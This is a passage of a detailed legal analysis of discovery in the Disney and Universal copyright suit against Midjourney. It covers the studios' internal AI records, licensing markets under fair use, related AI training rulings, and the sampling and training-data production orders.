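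One objection to Ghajar's argument is that a private practice cannot be a custom, because outsiders cannot accept it or complain about it. But the same is true of much training for public services. A photographer usually cannot tell whether either a public image generator or a studio's storyboard tool learned from a particular picture. Secrecy is a reason to be cautious about both kinds of evidence, but it does not explain why Richlin should allow one and refuse the other, so Midjourney's complaint seems right on this point.

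The dates of the studios' training are a bigger problem for Midjourney. It relies on a passage in *Wall Data*, the Ninth Circuit decision about custom, that refers to the custom "at the time", and it had been in business for about four years when Disney and Universal sued in June 2025. If a studio first trained a model on unlicensed pictures in 2026, it might have been following the AI companies' example, so the training would be weak evidence of what copyright owners considered reasonable when Midjourney built its early models. A record of such training from 2022 would be much stronger evidence.

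The motion also stretches custom beyond training. Grant quotes it as including studios that are "scraping the internet and investing in tools that do the same". Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI might have counted under that definition had it gone ahead. But investing is much weaker evidence of what a studio considers fair than collecting the pictures itself, because an investor does not necessarily approve of how a company collected its data. Disney's plan was also built around a licence for its characters.

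EMARKETER's *Midjourney’s Hollywood fight shows why creative brands need an AI paper trail* describes another argument, that the studios' internal use of AI for storyboards and production could undercut their claim that AI training harms the market for their works. Internal use alone is not enough to undercut that claim, because the public never sees a storyboard. The records would be more useful if they showed whether the studio had tried to license its training pictures and what it found. Daily Journal reports that Kronstadt took an interest in licensing markets at the August hearing.

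### Which records the limit leaves out

The consumer limit could also leave Midjourney with an unrepresentative set of records, even if nobody at the studios acts in bad faith.

Suppose a studio has trained ten image models. Two make images of its characters for the public, and the studio trained those only on its own pictures because its lawyers checked the projects carefully. It trained the other eight, all internal, on pictures from the internet. The June order covers only the two public models, so Midjourney would see records of a studio that always used its own pictures, when it did so for only two of its ten models.

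The studios could then argue that the custom in their industry is to train on material they own or license, and the documents Midjourney had received would support them. A judge could prevent this by reopening discovery if the studios made that argument, or by barring them from making it. Either would be less burdensome than opening every internal file now. But Midjourney would have to notice the problem first, and it can't easily challenge a claim about eight models it doesn't know about.

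The "sufficient to show" standard adds to this risk, because a studio could produce a formal business plan and withhold a more candid board presentation. Removing the consumer limit would not solve this unless Kronstadt also ordered fuller production, at least for the types of document Midjourney named.

### The argument from unsettled law

Midjourney also argued that it is too early to rule out evidence about fair use. According to Grant, the motion cites other AI cases in which courts called fair use "an unsettled area of law" and were reluctant to limit the parties' evidence-gathering too early.

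This makes some sense because if discovery ended and the Ninth Circuit later held that the studios' internal training was relevant, the parties might have to reopen the case to collect records that the studios could have produced in 2026. Missing evidence can also decide the outcome. The lawyer James Lorin Silverberg told Grant that AI developers had won some earlier rulings partly because the copyright owners failed to prove market harm.

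But the standard of review weakens the argument. Midjourney had to show that the order was clearly wrong or contrary to law, and it is harder to show that Richlin misapplied the law when the law is unsettled. Uncertainty is a stronger argument before a magistrate judge, who is still free to choose the more generous course, than before a district judge reviewing that choice.

The argument also has no obvious limit. Almost any document about AI might become relevant under some future theory of fair use, so proportionality would do very little to restrict discovery in these cases. The New York judges faced the same uncertainty and still refused OpenAI's requests for the New York Times's internal AI records.

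### The studios' reply

Grant reports that the studios' lawyer, David Singer, called Midjourney's demand a "fishing expedition" and considered it an attempt to distract from Midjourney's own conduct. Singer also said the studios did not want to stop AI or close Midjourney, only to assert the rights of any copyright holder.

Gizmodo and Videomaker present these remarks as a response to the motion for review. But Grant says that Singer had made the "fishing expedition" remark "previously", which suggests it came from the earlier argument before Richlin.

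The legal objection that a request is a "fishing expedition" means that Midjourney is searching for something it has no good reason to expect to find. That is a reasonable criticism of a request for every internal dataset when Midjourney has not identified one. It would be less convincing against a narrow request, such as one for a sworn statement from each studio on whether it had trained an image model on pictures it neither owned nor licensed. Midjourney made the objection easier to sustain by also asking for business plans, board presentations and model weights.

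Singer's assurance about Midjourney's business is narrower than it sounds. Videomaker quotes a fuller version, in which the studios want Midjourney "to stop copying their movies and TV shows" and to stop distributing and displaying their characters. The first demand covers training. Midjourney can't delete a film from a finished model the way it would delete a file, so if the studios won on training, the court might require it to build new models without their works. That could be very expensive, though it would not shut the company down.

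The point about any copyright holder is a good answer to the unclean hands defense. It is a less complete answer on custom, because the studios are copyright owners and their own attitudes to copying could matter there.

The studios and Midjourney had finished their written arguments on the motion by 23 July, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The press accounts quote Singer's more general statements and do not describe the studios' legal arguments against review. The studios had the easier legal task because they did not need to persuade Kronstadt that Richlin had set the best limit on discovery. They could win on burden alone, even if Kronstadt doubted what Richlin had written about custom.

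Midjourney had meanwhile filed a separate motion asking Kronstadt to reject the claim that it contributed to infringement by its subscribers. The motion relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a US Supreme Court decision on when a company is responsible for what its customers copy. The AI records would have remained relevant even if Midjourney had won that motion, because the studios also accuse Midjourney of copying their works itself, and fair use is its main defence to that accusation.

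### A storyboard model trained on scraped images

An invented case extends Ghajar's storyboard example. A studio uses software to collect two million pictures from the internet without asking anyone, and trains an image model on them. Its artists use the model to sketch scenes for a film about one of the asserted characters. Nobody outside the production sees the sketches. The studio has a list of the websites it used, the dataset, the model weights and a board presentation on how much money the tool saved.

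Under the June order, the studio can withhold all four. The model makes images, and the images feature an asserted work, but the studio does not intend them for consumers. Under Midjourney's reading, the studio would have to produce all four unless a privilege protected them. Small changes to the facts alter the result under the order but not under Midjourney's reading:

| How the studio uses the model | Training records under the June order | Training records under Midjourney's reading |
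|---|---|---|
| Private storyboards only | Withheld | Produced |
| Private storyboards, one of which later appears in a book about the film | Open to argument | Produced |
| Finished shots of the character in the released film | Documents sufficient to show the training | Produced |
| Finished shots in another film with no asserted works in them | Withheld | Produced |

The book is a difficult case because the order covers only AI meant to make outputs "intended for consumers", according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. The studio could say it trained the model for planning and decided to publish a sketch much later. Midjourney could answer that the studio intended the sketch for consumers once it put it in a book. The two million training pictures are the same in all four rows, which best illustrates Midjourney's complaint that the limit has little to do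 with how a studio trains its models.

If Midjourney obtained the list of websites, it would have proof that one studio had copied pictures without permission on a particular date. That would be some evidence of custom, and the board presentation would strengthen it by showing that senior people knew about the tool. The evidence would be weaker if a few artists had built the model without telling anyone. Similar records from all three studio groups would be stronger evidence, because one company's conduct does not establish a custom across the industry.

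Even then, the records would help Midjourney only on the question of copying to train a model. They would not be evidence that copyright owners accept a service that sells pictures of their characters, because the studio in the example was drawing a character it owned. Midjourney could still lose over its pictures of Yoda even if it persuaded a jury that everyone in Hollywood trains AI this way.

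The same list would help much less with an unclean hands defence, mainly because Midjourney would still have to show that the studio's training had injured it. Midjourney can still cite the defence as a reason to ask for documents. Several AI companies have raised it, and publishers led by Elsevier asked a court to strike it from their case against Meta. In a later edition of the tracker, Williams calls that the first such challenge among the cases the firm follows. If the publishers succeed, other copyright owners may also try to have the defence struck, which would remove one of the grounds for requesting their AI records.

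On the invented facts, the closest Midjourney could come to an injury might be lost business. If sixty of the studio's artists cancelled subscriptions costing $120 a month because the new tool replaced them, Midjourney would lose

60 × $120 × 12 = $86,400 a year.

Midjourney would lose the same amount if the studio had trained the tool entirely on the studio's own drawings. To connect the loss to the misconduct, Midjourney would need to show that the studio could not have built a good enough tool without the scraped pictures.

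## The August 2026 hearing and the market for licences

Kronstadt heard Midjourney's motion for review in Los Angeles on 17 August 2026. The Daily Journal reports that he questioned the limits on discovery and suggested that the studios' use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and to Midjourney's fair use defence. The licensing argument is a stronger basis for Midjourney's request than custom or unclean hands, because a court has to consider the market for the work in every fair use case.

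Judges sometimes press an argument only to test it, however, and Kronstadt could still find that Richlin made no clear error. News coverage up to 17 October 2026 records no decision on the motion for review, and none had come to light by early December. The 17 October report, PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), lists Midjourney's separate motion about its subscribers' infringement as still pending but does not mention the motion for review.

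The wait matters because fact discovery was due to end by 21 September under the schedule the court issued in late 2025, according to the law firm McKool Smith. The same schedule required the parties to finish mediation by 19 August, two days after the hearing. The court may have moved those dates since, and Richlin was still approving arrangements for Midjourney's training data on 29 September. If Kronstadt rules for Midjourney, he may have to give the studios extra time to search their files.

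### Why it matters whether studios pay to train AI

The fourth fair use factor includes the market for licences. If AI developers usually pay for training material, a developer that takes it for free costs the copyright owners a fee. If hardly anyone pays, the owners have probably lost less, because few developers would have bought a licence.

The studios' own conduct is some evidence of whether AI developers would have paid for licences. The studios can afford licences and depend on copyright for their income. If even they train AI on other people's pictures without paying, it is harder to believe that other developers would have paid.

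Richlin's distinction between consumer-facing and internal AI has little to do with this argument. If a studio trains a model on a photographer's pictures without paying, the photographer loses a licence fee whether the studio uses the model for private storyboards or for a released film, though the fee for private use might be lower.

### A studio that pays and a studio that scrapes

Two hypothetical studios each train an internal storyboard model on four million photographs. Studio A pays a picture library $2 million, or 50 cents each, for permission to use them. Studio B downloads its photographs from the internet and pays nothing. Both could withhold their training records under the June order.

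Studio A's contract would mostly help the studios. It would show that somebody could supply training pictures in bulk and that a buyer thought them worth the price. It would also be awkward for Midjourney, which told the court in October 2025 that no market existed for the data needed to train such models.

Midjourney could still make use of the price. At 50 cents a picture, permission to train on 1,000 frames of a film would cost

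1,000 × $0.50 = $500,

compared with maximum statutory damages of $150,000 for the same film. The studios would answer that a frame of *Frozen* is worth more than a stock photograph, and that a fee for private storyboards says little about the fee for a service with millions of subscribers. Midjourney could add that Studio A was paying for certainty. A cautious company may buy a licence that it does not legally need, because the licence costs less than a lawsuit.

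Studio B's records look better for Midjourney. They would show that a wealthy company whose business depends on copyright did not treat payment as a normal cost of training. But scraping without paying does not prove that no licences were for sale, so Studio B's reasons for scraping matter more than the scraping itself.

Suppose an executive at Studio B wrote in an email that no library could supply four million suitable pictures. That would help Midjourney, because it suggests that the market for licences did not work. If the executive instead wrote that a library had quoted $2 million and that nobody would notice if the studio scraped the pictures, the email would embarrass Studio B but help the studios on the fourth factor, because it would prove that a seller existed and show how large the lost fee was.

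The dataset would be the same in both versions. A court interested in licensing would therefore learn more from price quotes, negotiations and emails about why a studio did or did not pay than from the datasets and model weights Midjourney also wants. The "sufficient to show" standard lets a studio leave out most of those records.

Neither studio's habits would prove much alone. Studio A's purchase might be an experiment, and Studio B's scraping might be the work of one careless team. A market needs a number of buyers and sellers, and even complete records from Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. would cover only three buyers. Since June 2025 the studios have also had a good reason to pay for training pictures regardless of the state of the market, because scraping them would look terrible in this lawsuit, so purchases from before then would be better evidence.

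Both hypothetical studios also need other people's photographs, but Stein held in the New York Times case that the relevant market is the one for the plaintiff's own works. What the Hollywood studios have sold, offered or refused to sell to AI developers, as in Disney's abandoned agreement with OpenAI, is therefore better evidence than what they have bought.

### Why counting lost licence fees can be circular

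Suppose Midjourney trained on those 1,000 frames, and the film's owner says it lost a $500 fee. If the training was fair use, Midjourney needed no licence and the owner had no right to the $500; otherwise, the owner did lose it. The court is supposed to use the loss to decide whether the training was fair use, but it can't count the loss until it has decided that.

A copyright owner can claim a lost licence fee for any use. A critic who quotes a paragraph from a novel has arguably cost the novelist a fee. If courts counted every such fee, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

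The usual answer comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision about a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up an organisation that sold photocopying licences, so their lost fees counted.

This approach makes evidence of real transactions important, which helps Midjourney's discovery request. The approach is still partly circular, because companies buy more licences when they expect to lose in court. A few rulings against AI developers could help create the market that later judges treat as evidence of harm.

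### The three rulings of 2025

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the 2025 ruling most favourable to copyright owners. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service that includes short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross, a start-up, used the headnotes to train a competing search tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas found harm to both Thomson Reuters' research business and its right to sell its data for training.

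In 2023, Bibas left the question of market harm to a jury. He later changed his mind, partly because Ross had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential market for training data. The Ninth Circuit similarly held in *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020) that a defendant claiming fair use must produce favourable evidence about the relevant markets. Midjourney can reasonably say that it needs the studios' licensing records to do that.

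Another part of the *Ross* ruling is less helpful to Midjourney. In a passage discussed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Bibas wrote that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough" and that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. On that view, a studio can lose a training fee without being in the AI business. But Bibas was considering a company's use of its own material, which is more like Disney's custom Adobe models than the scraping that Midjourney alleges. His ruling leaves open whether a studio's refusal to pay other owners could be evidence of a weak market.

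Two California judges ruled for AI developers four months later. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train the chatbot Claude. FBT Gibbons' *Midjourney Faces Disney Lawsuit Just as Court Backs Fair Use* reports that on 23 June Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative". The authors argued that Anthropic had harmed an emerging market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop but wrote that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

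In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with Alsup on many points but reached the same result on lost training fees. He held that the loss of a fee for a transformative use does not count under the fourth factor, because the analysis would otherwise be circular. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a legal guide, reads the case more mildly, as holding that courts may not presume a training market exists and that plaintiffs must prove both the market and the harm. That understates the ruling, because on Chhabria's reasoning even proof of a thriving licensing market would not have helped the plaintiffs.

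These two rulings would help Midjourney less if a court found that its training was not transformative. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not complain that Claude's answers reproduced their books, whereas the studios have pages of Midjourney's pictures of Yoda and Spider-Man. If a court decided that Midjourney trained its model in order to sell such pictures, Chhabria's reason for excluding lost fees would no longer apply.

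Midjourney's best legal argument about training licences would also make the documents it wants less relevant. If *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are right, Midjourney has less to fear from the fourth factor but less reason to see the studios' licensing records, since it would not matter whether anyone pays for training. If *Ross* is right, the records matter a great deal, but only because Midjourney could lose over them.

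At the discovery stage, Midjourney can reasonably answer that nobody knows yet which approach Kronstadt will take. The studios still claim harm to licensing markets, and a defendant can normally get evidence about a claim the other side is making. The studios could make the records mostly irrelevant by dropping that claim, but they would then lose one of their arguments about market harm.

### Appeals and the cases of 2026

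The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, upheld the *Ross* ruling on 29 September 2026, six weeks after Kronstadt's hearing. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

The facts were bad for Ross. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes. Ross advertised its tool as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

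In the summary at the start of its opinion, the court relies on Ross's ambition to compete directly with Thomson Reuters by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose", and describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Some accounts describe a much broader ruling. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), for example, states that the court held that AI training is not fair use if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

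Ross's tool also differed from Midjourney's in that it found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that the headnotes were not very creative and that Ross competed with its plaintiff more directly than the big chatbot companies compete with the plaintiffs suing them. Midjourney can point out that its model makes new pictures, but the studios can respond that films are much more creative than headnotes, and that a Midjourney picture of Batman might replace one a customer would have bought from a licensee.

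Campaigners on both sides expect the decision to matter beyond legal research. Madigan (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*.

In April, the same appeals court had found in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards that governments had written into their building codes. The law firm Sterne Kessler says the result depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the website had taken over its market. Even if the defendant has the burden of proving fair use, a copyright owner with no evidence of its losses risks losing.

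None of this binds Kronstadt, and the Ninth Circuit has not had a chance to decide the question in either of the 2025 California cases. Anthropic settled *Bartz*, for $1.5 billion according to Mills, so the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's reasoning in that case. The settlement does not establish a price for training licences either, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair, and the claims he sent towards trial concerned pirated copies, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports.

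In *Kadrey*, the authors asked in 2026 for permission to appeal before the case ended. According to Williams, Chhabria refused, saying the question was difficult but a final judgment was not far off. The appeal would not have settled the licensing point, because it concerned whether pirating a book for training is infringement even if the training itself is fair use.

The next California ruling may come from *Concord v. Anthropic*, the song lyrics case, in which music publishers raise the licensing question directly. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using their lyrics while the case continued. She made the same circularity objection, saying the publishers were asking the court "to define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether training was fair use (Brittain, 2025).

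The publishers have since asked Lee to rule on fair use without a trial, arguing that Anthropic harmed the potential market for licensed lyrics as training data. In a supporting brief, the recording industry's trade body argues that this market already exists (RIAA, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists a hearing on 21 October 2026 but no decision. If Lee accepts the publishers' argument, the studios will have a recent California ruling that lost training fees count as market harm, and Midjourney will have a better reason to ask who actually pays such fees.

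The law remains unsettled on the point Kronstadt raised. Judges increasingly agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, as the law firm Morrison Foerster observed early in 2026, but they disagree sharply about other issues, including whether to count lost training fees. Bibas counted them, and the two California judges did not.

### Whether the licensing argument avoids Richlin's objections

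The licensing argument largely avoids Richlin's objection about transformative use, because Midjourney would be using the records to show whether people buy and sell permission to train, which is a fact about the market rather than anyone's purpose in copying. Transformative use could still matter later, since under *Kadrey* it determines whether lost fees count at all. But a court would decide whether Midjourney's use was transformative by looking at what Midjourney did with the studios' works, so the studios' records would not be needed to prove it.

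The argument avoids the unclean hands objection completely. Studio A did nothing wrong, and its contract is just as relevant as Studio B's scraping.

Richlin's other objections are harder to overcome. A studio's purchase of someone else's photographs is only indirect evidence of the market harm that Richlin considered relevant. The finding on burden also remains. Kronstadt would need to conclude that Richlin overlooked the licensing market when weighing the internal records, even though Richlin accepted that those records were potentially relevant to the market for the asserted works.

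The argument would also justify a narrower order than the one Midjourney requested, covering the training licences that each studio bought, sought, offered or refused, and its reasons, whether or not the AI was meant for consumers. Complying with that order would take much less work than searching every internal AI project. The argument would give Midjourney little claim to the model weights, because they contain no record of what a studio paid.

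## What Midjourney itself must hand over, July to September 2026

While Midjourney waited for a ruling on the studios' AI records, it agreed to hand over far more of its own. Richlin approved two agreements in August 2026 about what Midjourney's subscribers had typed and received, and a third on 29 September about the pictures and videos used to train its models. Midjourney was also trying to get rid of one of the studios' claims. If it succeeded, that would change what the subscribers' records could be used to prove.

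### Sampling the subscribers' jobs

Tens of millions of Midjourney's jobs (stored records of prompts and outputs) may involve the studios' characters. Nobody could review every picture, so the two sides agreed to use random samples.

There are two orders, one for private jobs and one for public jobs, because Midjourney has a "stealth mode" that lets subscribers make pictures privately. Twigger goes through both orders in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, a podcast episode for trial lawyers. The court entered the order on private jobs, docket 152, on 10 August. The parties signed their agreement on public jobs, docket 166, the same day. Richlin approved it on 12 August, and the court filed it on 14 August.

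Both orders use the same method:

1. Midjourney searches its database for keywords associated with a character or group of characters. The orders call each set of keywords a "character bucket".
2. It applies a calculation called SHA-256 to the identifier of every matching job, which produces a string of characters called a hash.
3. It sorts the hashes and hands over the 385 jobs with the lowest values. If the search finds fewer than 385 jobs, it hands over all of them.
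4. Someone responsible at Midjourney signs a certification that it followed the method and left out no eligible job.
5. Midjourney gives the studios a list of every eligible identifier and its hash.

The hashes shuffle the jobs in a way that anyone can repeat. Suppose a bucket held five jobs, numbered 1 to 5, and the order called for two of them. The SHA-256 hashes of those numbers begin 6b86, d473, 4e07, 4b22 and ef2d. Jobs 4 and 3 have the lowest hashes, so Midjourney would hand over those two. Nobody could have guessed that from the numbers, but the studios could check it by running the same calculation. Midjourney must also certify that it used the real identifiers from its database, since it could otherwise make up identifiers to influence which jobs are selected.

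The list lets the studios confirm that they received the right 385 jobs. It also shows how many jobs the search found, which they need to turn a percentage into a total. Twigger had never seen an order require such a list.

The list of hashes is a weaker check on the search itself, because Midjourney compiles it. If a job were missing from the list, the remaining hashes would still look correct. The studios could discover the gap only by searching for jobs they already know about, such as those their own investigators created.

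The keywords are a bigger limitation. A search for Spider-Man's name, for example, would miss the "Superhero fight scene" prompt in the complaint. Unless the keywords are unusually broad, the samples will be better evidence of what subscribers get when they ask for a character than of how often characters appear when subscribers don't ask for them.

If 10,000 subscribers type the same prompt, their requests count as 10,000 jobs under the orders, because each produces different pictures. A job that matches several buckets stays in all of them. A request for Captain America, Iron Man and Thor could therefore count three times, so adding up the buckets would overstate the number of jobs.

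For each sampled job, Midjourney must supply more than twenty pieces of information besides the pictures. They include the subscriber's plan, whether Midjourney published or moderated the job, and the identifier of any earlier job it was based on. That identifier can reveal that a subscriber worked towards a picture of Batman over several attempts. But a random sample will often include only one of those attempts, and a subscriber who starts again with new wording may leave no such link. Midjourney can remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but it must explain each removal.

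### What 385 jobs can and cannot show

The number comes from a standard statistical formula, often called Cochran's formula. The parties wanted to estimate what share of a bucket shows the character, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. The calculation is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

which rounds up to 385. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.05 is the margin of error. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which assumes that half the jobs show the character. That is the hardest case to estimate, so the sample is large enough for any other share too.

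The margin of error for the percentage hardly depends on the size of the bucket, but the margin for the total grows in proportion to it. If 70% of the sampled jobs show the character, the estimate for a bucket of 50,000 jobs is 35,000, give or take 2,500. For a bucket of 50 million, it is 35 million, give or take 2.5 million.

The sample works badly when few of the jobs show the character, which could happen if the keywords are ambiguous. A search for "Flash", for example, might return requests for the DC superhero along with thousands for flash photography.

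If such a search finds 10 million jobs and 8 of the 385 sampled jobs show the superhero, the estimated share is 2.1%, or about 208,000 jobs. The promised margin of five percentage points is useless here, because it would put the share anywhere from below zero to about 7%. A Wilson interval, which handles small percentages better, runs from about 1.1% to 4.1%, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 106,000 to 405,000 jobs. To estimate a 2.1% share to within a twentieth of its value, the studios would need to sample about 72,000 jobs.

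The music publishers suing Anthropic had a much harder version of this problem. Anthropic assumed that only 0.006% of the relevant chatbot records would be of interest. According to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers accepted that figure for the sake of argument and asked for 24.5 million records, while Anthropic offered 1 million. The judge in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* ordered 5 million. At the assumed rate, 5 million records would contain about 300 of interest, and a sample of 385 would usually contain none. Midjourney's samples can be far smaller because the keyword search removes most irrelevant jobs first.

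The problem is also less serious for Midjourney's public jobs. Midjourney had 30 days to give the studios a report on every public job in the buckets, including the prompt but not the pictures. The studios can read all the prompts, choose the interesting ones and open the pictures at the links provided, or ask Midjourney for the file if a link no longer works. For private jobs they have only the samples, unless they persuade Richlin to order more.

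### What the parties can still argue about

Neither side may argue that the samples are unrepresentative. Experts may use them to estimate how many prompts produced pictures of a given character or franchise.

The parties kept every other objection, including the most important one, over whether a picture of a character infringes copyright. Midjourney could accept an estimate of 35 million pictures of Batman and still argue that they are fair use or that its subscribers made them.

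Midjourney and the studios also disagree about which characters belong in the case. The public order lists some disputed characters separately, and Midjourney has to search for those only if the court decides they belong or the parties agree to include them. Midjourney could therefore accept the search method without conceding that every character is relevant.

ACEDS points out that even an undisputed count would not settle statutory damages, because those depend on the number of works. The count is more useful for assessing market harm, because millions of pictures of Batman are more likely to replace licensed ones than a few hundred are. It could also affect how much a jury awards for each work.

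### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

In the New York litigation, OpenAI had to produce far more records, but the plaintiffs cannot check the selection in the same way. The news publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. In August 2025 they accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed searching that sample for keywords and producing only the matches.

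On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. Wang noted that OpenAI had relied on the Anthropic judge's use of Cochran's formula but could not explain why it should not hand over its entire sample, as Anthropic had to.

OpenAI then appealed to Stein, the district judge. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. But Wang considered even logs without the publishers' articles relevant to fair use. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that such logs could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work more generally.

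Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the court's confidentiality order protected users well enough. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* (2026) quotes him as writing that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". To change Richlin's order on the studios' AI records, Midjourney must likewise show that the order was clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

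In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Twigger thinks a small sample that the other side can check may be worth more than a huge one that it can't. That is true for estimating a percentage. But the publishers got a sample of ordinary use that nobody had filtered by keyword, and the studios gave up that kind of sample for private jobs. Such a sample could show how often Spider-Man appears when a subscriber asks only for a superhero.

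### Copies of the training data

The subscribers' jobs cannot show which films Midjourney trained on, but the order of 29 September deals with that. PayAuthors reports that the order covers versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's image model, as well as its video model.

Midjourney must identify everywhere it stores the image and video datasets for those models. It must then copy all of the data, with captions and other details, into online storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot access. The copies include any embedding vectors Midjourney has kept, which are lists of numbers that represent what a picture contains. Similar pictures have similar vectors, so the vectors may help the experts find frames from *Frozen* that have no useful caption.

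Midjourney must also supply a manifest, or inventory, and a declaration under penalty of perjury that it left nothing out. A named person must sign the declaration, and the studios can question that person under oath. The two sides share the cost of moving and storing the data. Once Midjourney has complied, it has met its duty to produce the datasets.

The order resulted from Midjourney's choice in November 2025 to use Rule 33(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party answer a written question by handing over records that contain the answer. A further order on 7 August 2026 also preceded the final agreement.

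The studios' experts can now search the data for frames from the studios' films and programmes. This could settle whether Midjourney is right that few, if any, of its training images are such frames. If the experts find thousands from one film, Midjourney will have trouble denying that it copied the film, though it can still call the copying fair use.

### The narrower ruling for the artists

Midjourney had disclosed less in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case in northern California. In June 2025 it defeated the artists' request in that case for all its training datasets. *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that Midjourney objected partly because the data ran to petabytes, and said each petabyte was roughly equal to 500 billion pages of text.

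Magistrate Judge Cisneros allowed the artists to obtain only the datasets from one organisation, LAION, mainly because the copyright claims in their complaint concerned works in two LAION datasets. Those datasets list the web addresses of 400 million and 5.85 billion images. Cisneros wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) that the artists could not use discovery as a "fishing expedition" for claims they had not made. The studios' lawyer later used the same phrase against Midjourney.

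The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that their pictures were a tiny part of its training data. Cisneros replied that the third fair use factor compares what the defendant took with the whole original work, not with the whole dataset. On that view, Midjourney gains little under the third factor by arguing that the studios' films are a small fraction of its data.

Cisneros let the artists ask again if they could explain why the contents of the other datasets would matter to fair use. By 13 January 2026, Midjourney had given them 4,944 documents and had largely finished handing over the relevant training data, partly on hard drives, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026).

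The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their works wherever it found them, without tying their claims to any particular dataset, so all of its training data is potentially relevant. The breadth of their claims and Midjourney's agreement to the September order explain most of the difference between the two cases.

### The motion based on *Cox v. Sony*

In July 2026, Midjourney moved for partial judgment on the pleadings against the contributory infringement claim. It asked Kronstadt to decide the claim from the complaints and answers, without looking at evidence.

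The Supreme Court decided *Cox*, on which the motion relies, on 25 March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider whose customers were downloading pirated songs. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices but cut off only a handful of customers. The Court still ruled unanimously for Cox, though two of the nine justices disagreed with the majority's reasoning. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that Cox won because it had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it.

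Knowing that customers infringe is therefore not enough. The company must intend the infringement, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

Midjourney can draw many things that nobody owns, so the studios will probably have to prove that it encouraged infringement. Midjourney says they have not alleged this, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

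The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They also argued that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

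Other courts have ruled both ways. *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes Midjourney as following OpenAI's successful strategy. In August, Judge Stein refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft, according to the same publication's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

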